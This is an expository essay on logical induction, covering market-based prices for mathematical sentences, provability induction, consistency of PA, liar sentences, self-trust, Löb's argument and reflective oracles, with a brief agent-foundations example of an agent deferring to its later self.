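On day n the predictor assigns a probability Pₙ(φ) to every sentence φ. This probability is also the price in dollars at which the predictor must buy and sell shares that are worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

A second program, the deductive process, releases theorems and never withdraws them. By day n it has released a finite set, Dₙ. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters, so each theorem appears eventually, though often very late.

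Each trader is also a program that outputs, for each day, a rule for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. An efficient trader must compute its rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The rule must also be continuous in the prices, so a trader that buys φ below 60 cents and sells it above that price must reduce its orders gradually as the price approaches 60 cents.

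A trader can profit without any view about which sentences are true. If φ is cheaper than ¬¬φ, it can buy φ and sell ¬¬φ, and it will profit whatever φ means.

Many shares will not have paid out by day n, so we need a way to value them to define a successful trader. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A trader's cash and shares have some total worth in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these worths, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above, which means it risks a limited amount for possible gains that have no limit.

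Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. By the end of day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and the trader's net worth in the worst plausible world is −$49.50. From day 100, every plausible world values each share at $1. The trader then gains 50 cents on every share it has bought or will buy, so it exploits the market.

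A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two sentences, φ and ψ, where PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process has released "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Unlike the Dutch book condition, this criterion allows a better-informed bookie to win some money, which makes it weak enough for a computable predictor to satisfy.

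### How a program can find the prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and their orders depend on the prices that the program must set. The case of a single trader is simpler. Any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, then raising any result below 0 to 0 and lowering any result above 1 to 1. Since the trader's rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit.

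If the trader orders (0.7 − price) shares of φ, the fixed point is a price of 0.7, at which it orders nothing. If it buys one share at any price, the fixed point is 1. The program searches for rational prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain therefore stays below $1.

The program merges all efficient traders into one so that it can deal with them together. It lists them by pairing each possible program with each polynomial time limit, and trader number k joins on day k. Each trader appears in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A version with budget b scales down its orders whenever they could make it lose more than b dollars in some plausible world. The version of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in the merged trader, so the merged trader can never lose more than $2.

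Suppose that some efficient trader exploited the market. One of its budgeted versions would exploit it too. That version's gains would be unlimited, while the others can lose at most $2 in total, so the merged trader would also exploit the market. But the program sets prices so that the merged trader always gains less than $1. Hence no efficient trader exploits the market. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Yuan's post, calls the merged trader a "super-bookie" and points out that it is computable but not efficient.

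The budgets also explain how the prices improve. A trader that has lost its budget places no more orders and stops affecting the prices, while a trader with secure gains can place larger orders.

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. Similar arguments show that P∞ is coherent, so the price of every theorem tends to 1. But a predictor can converge to a coherent assignment and still be useless in the meantime, so its prices also need to be reasonable before proofs are found.

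### Provability induction

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, a result they call provability induction. The sentences must be easy to produce, but their proofs can be arbitrarily long, so the deductive process might release φ₁ after one day, φ₂ after ten and φ₃ after a hundred.

The proof describes a trader that would exploit any market without this property. For a small margin, say one cent, the trader waits for a day n on which the price of φₙ is below 99 cents, buys one share, and holds it until the process has released enough to settle φₙ. It then collects $1 and starts waiting again. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 99 cents for infinitely many n, the trader would make more than a cent infinitely often and never have more than $1 at risk. A logical inductor can't be exploited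 this way, so its price for φₙ on day n is below 99 cents for only finitely many n. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

The trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so it buys fractions of a share when the price is near the threshold. The trader must also be efficient, but checking whether φₙ has been settled can be slow, so it spends only a limited time on this each day and may detect a payout long after it was due. Neither requirement affects the argument, because the trader can keep trading for an unlimited number of days.

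Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. PA cannot prove that it always does so, but it can prove each instance, "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", because running prg on n produces a proof. Since these sentences are easy to write down, the probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, even if running prg on n takes far longer than n days. They compare this to G. H. Hardy checking the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After enough of Ramanujan's claims had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had proved it.

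The choice to check φₙ on day n is arbitrary. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficient sequence, so the market eventually prices two new theorems a day correctly and, by the same reasoning, n² theorems by day n. The prices also stay near 1 on all later days.

### No contradiction up to a given length

Con(PA, k) is the sentence "no proof of ⊥ from PA has k or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, it proves this sentence for every k, since there are only finitely many strings of that length and PA can check that none of them is such a proof. So for any computable function f, the sentences Con(PA, f(n)) are all theorems, and they are easy to write because they can use the definition of f instead of the value of f(n). Provability induction therefore applies, and the price of Con(PA, f(n)) on day n tends to 1.

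The function f can grow extremely fast. For example, f(n) can be Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which is computable. In its usual version, Ack(1, 1) is 3, Ack(2, 2) is 7 and Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, which has too many digits to write out. The sentence for day 4 states that PA has no proof of ⊥ with Ack(4, 4) or fewer symbols. This sentence is short, and the market can price it without computing Ack(4, 4). On day 4 the deductive process has released only theorems with proofs of up to four characters, while the obvious proof of this sentence checks every string of up to Ack(4, 4) symbols.

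Suppose a share of Con(PA, Ack(4, 4)) costs 80 cents on day 4. The trader from the last argument buys one and waits, perhaps for more than Ack(4, 4) days, until a proof appears. It makes 20 cents and then buys another underpriced sentence, on which it may have to wait incomparably longer. It never runs out of days, so it would still exploit a market that underpriced these sentences infinitely often. Since a logical inductor cannot be exploited, its price for Con(PA, Ack(n, n)) on day n must stay above 99 cents from some day onward. This trader gives no useful idea of when that day comes. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader would profit faster.

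The function f could instead run a different search for a contradiction on each input, and the market would come to price each search as a failure by day n. But when this starts depends on f. No computable function grows fastest, so no single function's prices would cover all the others, and the market never finishes learning that PA is consistent up to every computable length.

### Stronger theories and inconsistent ones

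PA can prove the outcome of a finite search for proofs in another theory as easily as in its own. The result therefore extends to every consistent theory T with a mechanically recognisable set of axioms. For any computable f, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of ⊥ from T has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. If Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is consistent, a logical inductor that receives only theorems of PA comes to trust it in this sense. ZFC is stronger than PA, since it proves Con(PA), and an agent that acted only on proofs in PA could not come to trust it this way.

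If PA is consistent, a logical inductor also comes to trust, correctly, that the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent. This does not lead it to trust the theory's claim that PA is inconsistent.

Assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction is a very crude rule, but it would do equally well on everything in the last two paragraphs. The rule even corrects itself, because an inconsistent theory has a finite proof of a contradiction and the search will reach it. Until then, the rule is wrong about that theory, possibly for a very long time.

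A logical inductor does better than the crude rule on inconsistent theories. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be an efficient sequence of inconsistent theories. PA proves each sentence "Tₙ is inconsistent", since a contradiction is a finite object that PA can check. Provability induction therefore applies again, and the price of "Tₙ is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1, however long the shortest contradictions are. For instance, let Tₙ be PA together with the false axiom "prg(n) = 3", where prg is the slow program that prints only 0, 1 or 2. Refuting Tₙ by running prg on n may take a million years. The crude rule counts every theory in this sequence as consistent on the day it comes up, and it never improves, because it does not learn from the theories it has already seen refuted.

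This result is the demanding one, because assuming consistency by default satisfies all the others but not this one, and switching the default to inconsistency would fail the others. It applies only when every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. If Tₙ is PA with the axiom "prg(n) = 0", some of the theories are consistent and others are not, and none of these results guarantees that the market can tell in advance which are which.

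### The general statement Con(PA)

If PA is consistent and sound about halting, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the general sentence Con(PA) converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from the non-dogmatism theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, which states that the limiting probability P∞(φ) is less than 1 if PA does not prove φ, and greater than 0 if PA does not refute φ. By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if it is consistent, and if it is also sound about halting, it does not refute Con(PA) either.

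Suppose that the price of Con(PA) tended to 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but its holdings would grow without limit. Since PA never refutes Con(PA), there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1. The trader's plausible worth would therefore be unlimited, and it would exploit the market. If the price tended to 1, a trader could exploit the market in the same way by selling.

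No trader ever collects these gains, because the deductive process never outputs Con(PA) or its negation. The shares have value only in worlds that the process has not ruled out. The definition of exploitation still counts such gains, which keeps the price away from 0 and 1. The worlds in which Con(PA) is false correspond to nonstandard models of PA, which no theorem of PA can rule out.

A trader therefore cannot gain influence by being right about Con(PA). Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, suggests in a comment on Yuan's post that if mathematicians have some procedure for judging claims accurately before there is a proof, then presumably an efficient trader could use it and force the prices to be at least as accurate. That seems right for claims that the deductive process later settles. But a trader that shared most mathematicians' confidence in Con(PA) could only buy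 shares that never pay out and that remain worthless in the worst plausible world, so its budget would never grow.

How near to 0 or 1 can the limiting price be? Garrabrant and colleagues give a bound that depends on κ(φ), roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. There is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

- P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)) if PA does not refute φ, and
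- P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)) if PA does not prove φ.

The bound is very weak, and it does not imply that the price is high. If κ were 1,000 for Con(PA), the bound would guarantee only that the limiting price is at least about C·10⁻³⁰¹ away from 0 and 1. That would allow a limiting price of 0.01 as well as one of 0.999999.

This is consistent with the earlier results, because every particular sentence Con(PA, k) has a limiting price of 1, and coherence requires only that the general statement have a price no higher than any of its instances. An inductor for the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) shows how far apart these prices can be. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, but it proves its own inconsistency. The price of "this theory has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" therefore tends to 1 for every computable f, while the price of "this theory has no contradiction" tends to 0.

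### Programs that never halt

Con(PA) amounts to the claim that one particular program, the search for a proof of ⊥, never halts. The same contrast appears for other programs. A sequence of programs is efficient if their code is quick to write, however slowly they run.

| The programs in the sequence | What happens to the prices |
|---|---|
| All of them halt | On day n, "program n halts" tends to 1 |
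| None halts, and PA proves this of each one | On day n, "program n halts" tends to 0 |
| None halts, whether or not PA can prove it | On day n, "program n halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, for every computable f |

If a program runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "it halts" above 0. For any computable number of steps, the market can still grow more confident that the program does not halt within that many steps. Garrabrant and colleagues say such programs go into a "don't hold your breath" category, together with some very slow programs that do eventually halt.

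None of this conflicts with Alan Turing's theorem that no algorithm decides, for every program, whether it halts. The prices are not decisions, since a price near 0 on one day can rise later if the program stops. A user who only needs to know whether a program will finish within a stated time can use the claims about f(n) steps. For the question of whether it runs forever, the market may give only a price somewhere between 0 and 1.

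### What this trust rests on

Most people who trust PA do so because they think its axioms are true of the natural numbers. A logical inductor can't trust PA for that reason, because it doesn't use the meanings of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe how a theorem prover for PA would send it a stream of statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", where each number stands for a sentence. The inductor becomes confident that PA will not produce a contradiction by finding patterns in the sentences proved so far. It would use the same method if the numbers stood for pixels in a webcam image.

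The theorems also assume that the theory behind the market is consistent, so neither they nor high prices for Con(PA, f(n)) can reassure someone who doubts that it is. If PA were inconsistent, the deductive process would eventually release sentences that contradict each other. From then on, no world would be plausible and no trader's plausible worth could grow, so any market would count as a logical inductor.

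Even for a consistent theory, the results give no bound on how long the user has to wait. They concern limits, and someone could replace all the prices for the first million days with zeros and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no logical inductor for a theory like PA can have a computable rule that takes a theorem φ and a margin ε and gives a day after which the price of φ is always above 1 − ε. With such a rule, a program could decide whether PA proves any given sentence φ by searching for a proof of φ and, in parallel, for a margin ε and a day, later than the rule allows, on which the price of φ is still 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the search through the prices eventually succeeds. But no program can decide what PA proves, so the rule cannot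 exist. A particular sequence of sentences might still have a known schedule under a particular algorithm, but the user would need a separate argument for it.

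## How a logical inductor trusts its own later predictions

Most of the prices a user would consult are guesses that the deductive process has not yet confirmed. Trust in PA covers only the theorems that the process releases, so trusting the market's later prices would also require trusting everything the market infers from patterns. Self-reference makes this harder. Traders who bet on whether the price of φ on day 100 will be above 0.7 can help to make that claim true or false, whereas their bets can't affect whether PA has a contradiction within a million symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues raise self-reference as an objection to their own results about programs that never halt. Gödel's and Turing's theorems rely on self-reference, so a market that predicts ordinary programs well might still fail on sentences about itself.

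PA can prove or disprove a sentence about any particular day's prices, since the market is a program. But the deductive process may release the proof long after that day, so the market has to price the sentence before the proof is available.

### Prices about current prices

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficient sequence of sentences, and let ψₙ be the claim "0.6 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.7", which concerns the price of φₙ on the same day. The introspection theorem states that the price of ψₙ on day n becomes accurate, except near the two endpoints. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, such as 1/n. Then there are errors εₙ, which also shrink to 0, such that

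- Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between 0.6 + δₙ and 0.7 − δₙ, and
- Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ if Pₙ(φₙ) does not lie between 0.6 − δₙ and 0.7 + δₙ.

On day 100, a margin of 1/n is one cent. The theorem then applies if φ₁₀₀ costs 65 cents or 75 cents, but not if it costs 60.5 cents. The endpoints can also change from day to day and depend on the prices.

A trader enforces this by buying ψₙ to the extent that the price of φₙ is well inside the interval. Whenever the trader buys, ψₙ is true and provable in PA, so the shares eventually pay $1. If ψₙ were priced noticeably below $1 on infinitely many of those days, the trader would exploit the market. Another trader sells ψₙ when the price of φₙ is well outside the interval.

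A logical inductor is computable, unlike the assignments that satisfy Christiano et al.'s reflection principle, but its errors about its own prices fade only over time. There is no guarantee that the error for a particular φ is small on a given day, since the market's prices may not yet reflect how ψ relates to φ.

### A liar sentence for each day

For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is provably equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8", where Pₙ(χₙ) is the market price of χₙ on day n. So χₙ is true if that price is below 0.8 and false otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price tends to 0.8 as n grows, and that if 0.8 is replaced by any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the price tends to that threshold. They call this paradox resistance.

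If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader who bought a share on each would gain at least 21 cents per share. If the price were 81 cents or more on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader who sold a share on each would keep at least 81 cents per share. Either trader would exploit the market, so from some day onward the price stays between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any narrower band around 80 cents.

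A stable price exists on a given day because traders' orders must vary continuously with price. Without that requirement, a trader could buy one share at any price below 80 cents and sell one share at 80 cents or above, so it would trade at every price.

The price is slightly below 0.8 on some days, which makes χₙ true, and at or slightly above 0.8 on others, which makes χₙ false. If an efficient trader could tell these days apart in advance, it could profit. A general theorem about bias implies that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often. This improves on the assignment that satisfies the reflection principle exactly, which can give probability 0.99 to a thousand liar sentences that are all false.

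Garrabrant and colleagues compare the situation to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability below 80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you grow confident that the claim is true, you make it false, and if you grow confident that it is false, you make it true. As 10am approaches, your probability gets so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

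### The expected value of a number one could compute

A later price is a number, so the market also needs a way to estimate numbers. A formula is a logically uncertain variable if the theory proves that exactly one number satisfies it. Examples are the output of a slow program, the price of φ on day 1,000, and the indicator of φ, written 1(φ), which is 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. The definitions here assume that the variable's value lies between 0 and 1.

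The expectation of such a variable X on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

On day 4, for example, the market might give probability 1 to X > 0, 0.9 to X > 1/4, 0.6 to X > 1/2 and 0.1 to X > 3/4. The expectation is then 2.6/4, or 0.65. The formula is based on a standard identity that the mean of a random variable between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve Pr(X > x). The more familiar method of multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results can fail here, because a market that has not yet learned that X has only one value might give high probability to several values at once, and the total could exceed 1. The formula always gives a number between 0 and 1.

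These expectations converge for each X and are additive in the long run. For an efficient sequence of sentences φₙ, the expectation of 1(φₙ) on day n approaches the price of φₙ.

### Today's price and a later price

A deferral function f assigns to each day n a later day f(n), such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. It must be possible to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so that a trader can recognise the later day when it comes. Write m for f(n). For an efficient sequence of sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

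Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)") tends to 0.

*Logical Induction* calls this result "no expected net update". It is a special case of a theorem about expected future expectations, which applies to any efficient sequence of logically uncertain variables, not only to sentences. Suppose that on day n the market gives probability 0.25 that the later price will be 0.9 and probability 0.75 that it will be 0.5. The expected later price is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, so today's price should be about 0.6.

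If φₙ cost only 40 cents today, a trader could buy one share of it and sell a bundle of shares that pays out the later price for 60 cents, gaining 20 cents. By introspection, φₙ and the bundle have nearly the same price on day m, whether that is about 90 cents or about 50. The trader then sells the share, buys back the bundle, and keeps roughly 20 cents even if φₙ is false. A market that allowed this infinitely often would be exploitable.

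Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for evidence. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already be convinced today. The logical inductor's rule also covers changes in the market's prices that come from computing for longer.

### From unbiased prices to trusted ones

A reasoner can satisfy this rule and still distrust its later self completely. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives φ probability 0.5 and is sure that its later self will work out the answer and then "react insanely". The later self will give φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The expected later probability is therefore 0.5, the same as the present one.

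A stronger theorem excludes this case. It multiplies both sides of the rule by a weight w between 0 and 1 that can depend continuously on the prices of day m:

Eₙ("Xₙ · w") − Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) · w") tends to 0.

Let Xₙ be the indicator of φ, and let w be 1 when the later price is high and 0 when it is low. For the reasoner who expects to react insanely, the first term is 0, because w is 1 only if φ is false. The second term is 0.5, because the later price is 1 with probability 0.5. A logical inductor can't keep having such expectations.

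The self-trust theorem follows the same pattern. For an efficient sequence of sentences φₙ, probabilities pₙ and positive widths δₙ,

Eₙ("1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ pₙ · Eₙ("Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)").

Ind is a softened test of whether the later price is above pₙ. It is 0 if the later price is pₙ or less, rises linearly to 1 as the price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and stays at 1 above that. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be less than the right only by an amount that tends to 0.

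The left side is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if φₙ is true and its later price passes the test. The right side is pₙ times the price of a ticket that pays $1 whenever the later price passes, whether or not φₙ is true. Suppose pₙ is 0.95, φₙ costs 30 cents today, and the market probability that its later price passes is 0.2. Then the ticket on the left must cost at least about 19 cents. Dividing 0.19 by 0.2 gives 0.95, so the market's probability for φₙ, given that its later price will be very high, is at least about 0.95, even though today's price is only 30 cents.

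The proof starts with day m, when the price of φₙ determines how much the right-hand ticket pays. That ticket pays nothing unless the price is above pₙ, so on day m the left-hand ticket is worth at least about pₙ times as much as the right-hand one. If this relation failed on day n, a trader could bet that it would hold by day m, as in the argument about today's price and a later one.

The theorem compares products, so it is weaker than the ratio suggests. If the market's probability that the later price passes the test shrinks to 0 as n grows, both sides shrink to 0 and the inequality holds automatically. In that case, the theorem does not constrain the market's probabilities conditional on the later price passing the test.

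### Why the test has to be soft

The theorem would be false with a sharp test, and a good reasoner should not satisfy that version. Let φₙ be a liar sentence about a later price, equivalent to "Pₘ(φₙ) < 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, φₙ is false, so a reasoner who learns this exact price should give φₙ a probability near 0. A logical inductor does this in its conditional prices. Deferring to the later price would be a mistake, because a reasoner who knows that price exactly also knows how its later self gets φₙ wrong.

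Someone who knows only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5 has no such advantage, because they can't tell whether it is slightly below 0.5, which would make φₙ true. Given only this information, the inductor's conditional price for φₙ is roughly 0.5, the same as the later price.

Both answers are compatible with the theorem. With pₙ = 0.49 and a width of 0.01, the test gives a value near 1, because the later price is almost certain to be near 0.5. The left-hand ticket then costs about 50 cents, more than the 49 cents the theorem requires. When pₙ = 0.5, the left-hand ticket is worthless, because it pays only if the later price is above 0.5, and then φₙ is false. The theorem therefore requires the right-hand ticket to become nearly worthless too. It does, because any excess over 0.5 will be only a tiny fraction of the width, and the soft test gives only that fraction as its value.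 A sharp test would give 1 for any excess, and the inequality would fail.

### Where Löb's argument stops

Löb's proof starts from the assumption that a theory proves □φ → φ. To try the proof on the market, we can read □φ as "the price of φ on day m will be above p" and take φ to be ⊥. Löb's auxiliary sentence S is then equivalent to □S → ⊥, which makes it another liar sentence, true exactly when its own price on day m is not above p.

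The market can follow most of the derivation approximately. A price for S noticeably above p would make S clearly false, and traders would sell it. For late days m, the market therefore assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that the price of S on day m will not be noticeably above p. This corresponds to line 9 of the proof, □S → ⊥. The original proof infers S at line 10 because S is equivalent to line 9.

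That inference fails here because S is the claim that its price won't exceed p at all, while the market assigns a probability near 1 only to the claim that its price won't exceed p noticeably. So the price of S stays near p instead of rising towards 1. Line 11, □S, would require a price above p, which nothing in the argument establishes. Armstrong's probabilistic version fails at the same step.

Self-trust about ⊥ does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, even though □⊥ → ⊥ is a consistency statement when □ means provability. Gödel's theorem concerns the general statement that no proof of any length proves ⊥. For the market, self-trust about ⊥ implies only that it expects the price of ⊥ on day m not to be noticeably above p. This is true for any late enough day, and PA can prove it by running the market up to that day.

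### What the guarantees leave open

Self-trust would be of little use to a user if the later prices were unreliable. A theorem on calibration addresses this. Suppose the market keeps assigning prices near 0.8 to some sentences in an efficiently computable sequence, and PA proves or refutes every sentence in the sequence. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 0.8 converges, it converges to about 0.8. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 0.8 infinitely often. This is close to the calibration that a user would want from a sound predictor, but the proportion can be far from 0.8 between those returns.

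Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular digit very far into π is even, and all false if it is odd. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, the market correctly learns to price each sentence at about 0.5. After the fourth block, either at least 90% of the sentences so far are true or at most 10% are, because the last 1,000 of the 1,111 are all true or all false. A user who judged the market by its record at that point would conclude that it was badly calibrated. The average error is sure to approach zero if the outcome of each earlier prediction becomes computable soon enough for traders to learn from it before the market makes the next one.

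The self-trust theorem holds even if the market's theory is false. For example, a market over PA + ¬Con(PA) becomes nearly certain that PA is inconsistent and expects to remain nearly certain.

The theorems also concern infinite sequences of claims, but a user usually wants to know about one claim. The claim that a certain program prints 17 on input 32 belongs to many efficient sequences, such as the claims that it prints 17 on input n, or that it prints n on input 32. The prices in each sequence eventually become reasonable, but the theorems don't guarantee that the price of this particular claim already is.

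The theorems guarantee little about any particular day. A result called closure under finite perturbations shows this: if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then one is a logical inductor if and only if the other is. Suppose a trader exploits one of the markets. A second trader can wait until the prices no longer differ, then place the first trader's orders in the other market, using a stored list of the first market's earlier prices where it needs them. The second trader misses the gains and losses of only finitely many days, so it exploits the other market.

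Like the accuracy guarantees, the self-trust theorem only requires errors to shrink eventually, so it allows failures on particular days. For example, if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices for day 1,000 to 0, the inductor might still assign complete confidence to those prices on day 999. In a further altered version, it might give probability 1 to both φ and ¬φ on day 1,000.

### Trusting the limit

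In the self-trust theorem, a program can compute which later day the price comes from, and PA can prove what that price is. The limiting price P∞(φ), however, may not be computable. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether some logical inductor over PA can also trust its limiting prices. One of his conditions is that PA proves the limit exists.

A small change to the algorithm satisfies this condition. If the algorithm ever finds a contradiction in the deductive process's output, it sets all prices to 0 from then on. PA can prove that if PA is consistent, the prices converge by the usual argument, and that if PA is inconsistent, they converge to 0. Since PA is in fact consistent, the new clause never runs.

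But the clause in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* does affect what the market expects, even though it never runs. By the non-dogmatism theorem, the limiting price of Con(PA) is below 1. If it is 0.7, the market gives probability 0.3 to PA being inconsistent, and PA proves that in that case every limiting price is 0. The market therefore does not trust its own limit. Its price for "1 + 1 = 2" approaches 1, while the limiting price it expects for that sentence approaches only 0.7. A reply to the post tentatively suggests changing the deductive process instead, so that it continues in another way if it ever finds a contradiction.

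### Leaving a decision to a later self

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's cautious agent could not hand control of the reservoir to an equally capable successor, because it could not prove in general that the successor's proofs were right. An agent that relies on a logical inductor doesn't need such a proof, and the theorem with weights shows what it can have instead. Suppose the agent is choosing between two plans for the floodgates, which it values today at 0.6 and 0.5. It expects the first plan's value to change to 0.8 or 0.4 by day m, with equal probability, and the second's to stay at 0.5.

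If the agent lets its later self choose, the later self will take the first plan when its value is 0.8 and the second, worth 0.5, when the first has fallen to 0.4. The average is 0.65. With the later self's choice as the weight, the theorem implies that the agent already values this arrangement at about 0.65 today, more than the 0.6 it would get from choosing now. The weight has to be continuous, so the later self must shift gradually from one plan to the other when their values are nearly equal. The agent accepts its later self's judgement without knowing which plan it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires.

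This is a real advance on the cautious agent, but it is far from enough to justify building successors. The theorem applies to the same market after more computation, so a successor with a different program, even a much better one, would need its own argument. Building a successor may also be a single decision, and the theorem allows the agent to be wrong about any single decision.

The example also assumes that each plan has a fixed value that the market can estimate regardless of which plan the later self chooses. If the agent is a program, its choice is a mathematical fact, so at most one of "I choose the first plan" and "I choose the second plan" is consistent with arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues offer no guarantee that a logical inductor's prices conditional on the false statement are reasonable. If the agent can learn a plan's value only by supposing that it chooses that plan,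 self-trust does not ensure that the values it compares are correct.

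## Self-prediction with oracles, Bayesian agents and heuristic estimators

A logical inductor is computable, but its trust in its own later predictions may fail on any particular day. Other designs for self-prediction have different limitations. A reflective oracle never gives a wrong answer about programs that use it, but no program can compute one. Some Bayesian agents learn to predict their own actions, provided their prior beliefs already cover those actions. A heuristic estimator, so far only a proposal, would revise its estimate of a quantity as arguments arrive and expect no error in its later estimates.

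### An oracle for programs that call it

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulates a simulation of itself, and neither finishes. A halting oracle would not help. This is a hypothetical device that reports whether any ordinary program halts, but it cannot in general predict programs that call it.

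Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle O that can. The programs may toss coins and call O. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number and M is a program that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle's answer depends on the probability that M outputs 1 when M itself runs with O:

- If the probability is above p, O answers 1.
- If it is below p, O answers 0.
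- If it is exactly p, O may answer at random.

An answer of 1 means that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p. Both statements are true when the probability equals p, so every answer is true and soundness holds from the start, without exceptions.

Suppose a program M is designed to make the oracle O wrong. M calls O(M, 0.5) and outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. If O answers 1 with probability r, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

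- If r is below 0.5, M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. The oracle must then always answer 1, so r = 1.
- If r is above 0.5, M outputs 1 with probability below 0.5. The oracle must then always answer 0, so r = 0.

Both cases are contradictory, which leaves r = 0.5. The oracle tosses a fair coin, M outputs the opposite, and M's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, so either answer is true. If M uses the threshold 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives r = 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. M outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer on every run, but the answer is about M's probability of outputting 1, not its output on that run.

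This resembles the way the liar sentence gets a consistent probability, and the existence proof again uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Programs can still learn each other's probabilities to any accuracy. A program calls O(M, 0.5), then uses 0.25 or 0.75 as the next threshold, depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten calls narrow the range to less than a thousandth, but no number of calls can establish that the probability is exactly 0.5.

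There are many reflective oracles. Suppose a machine M outputs the answer that O(M, 0.5) returns. M's probability of outputting 1 can then be 0, 0.5 or 1, since each is consistent with the oracle's rules. Two oracles can therefore give different answers about M and both be correct, because M's behavior depends on which oracle it uses.

### Choosing with the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between actions 0 and 1. The agent needs a program W(a) that simulates what would happen if it took action a, and a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

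(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The agent takes the action O(E, 0.5). Suppose action 0 earns $20, with utility 0.8, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.6. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the utilities were equal, the oracle could answer at random, and either action would be optimal.

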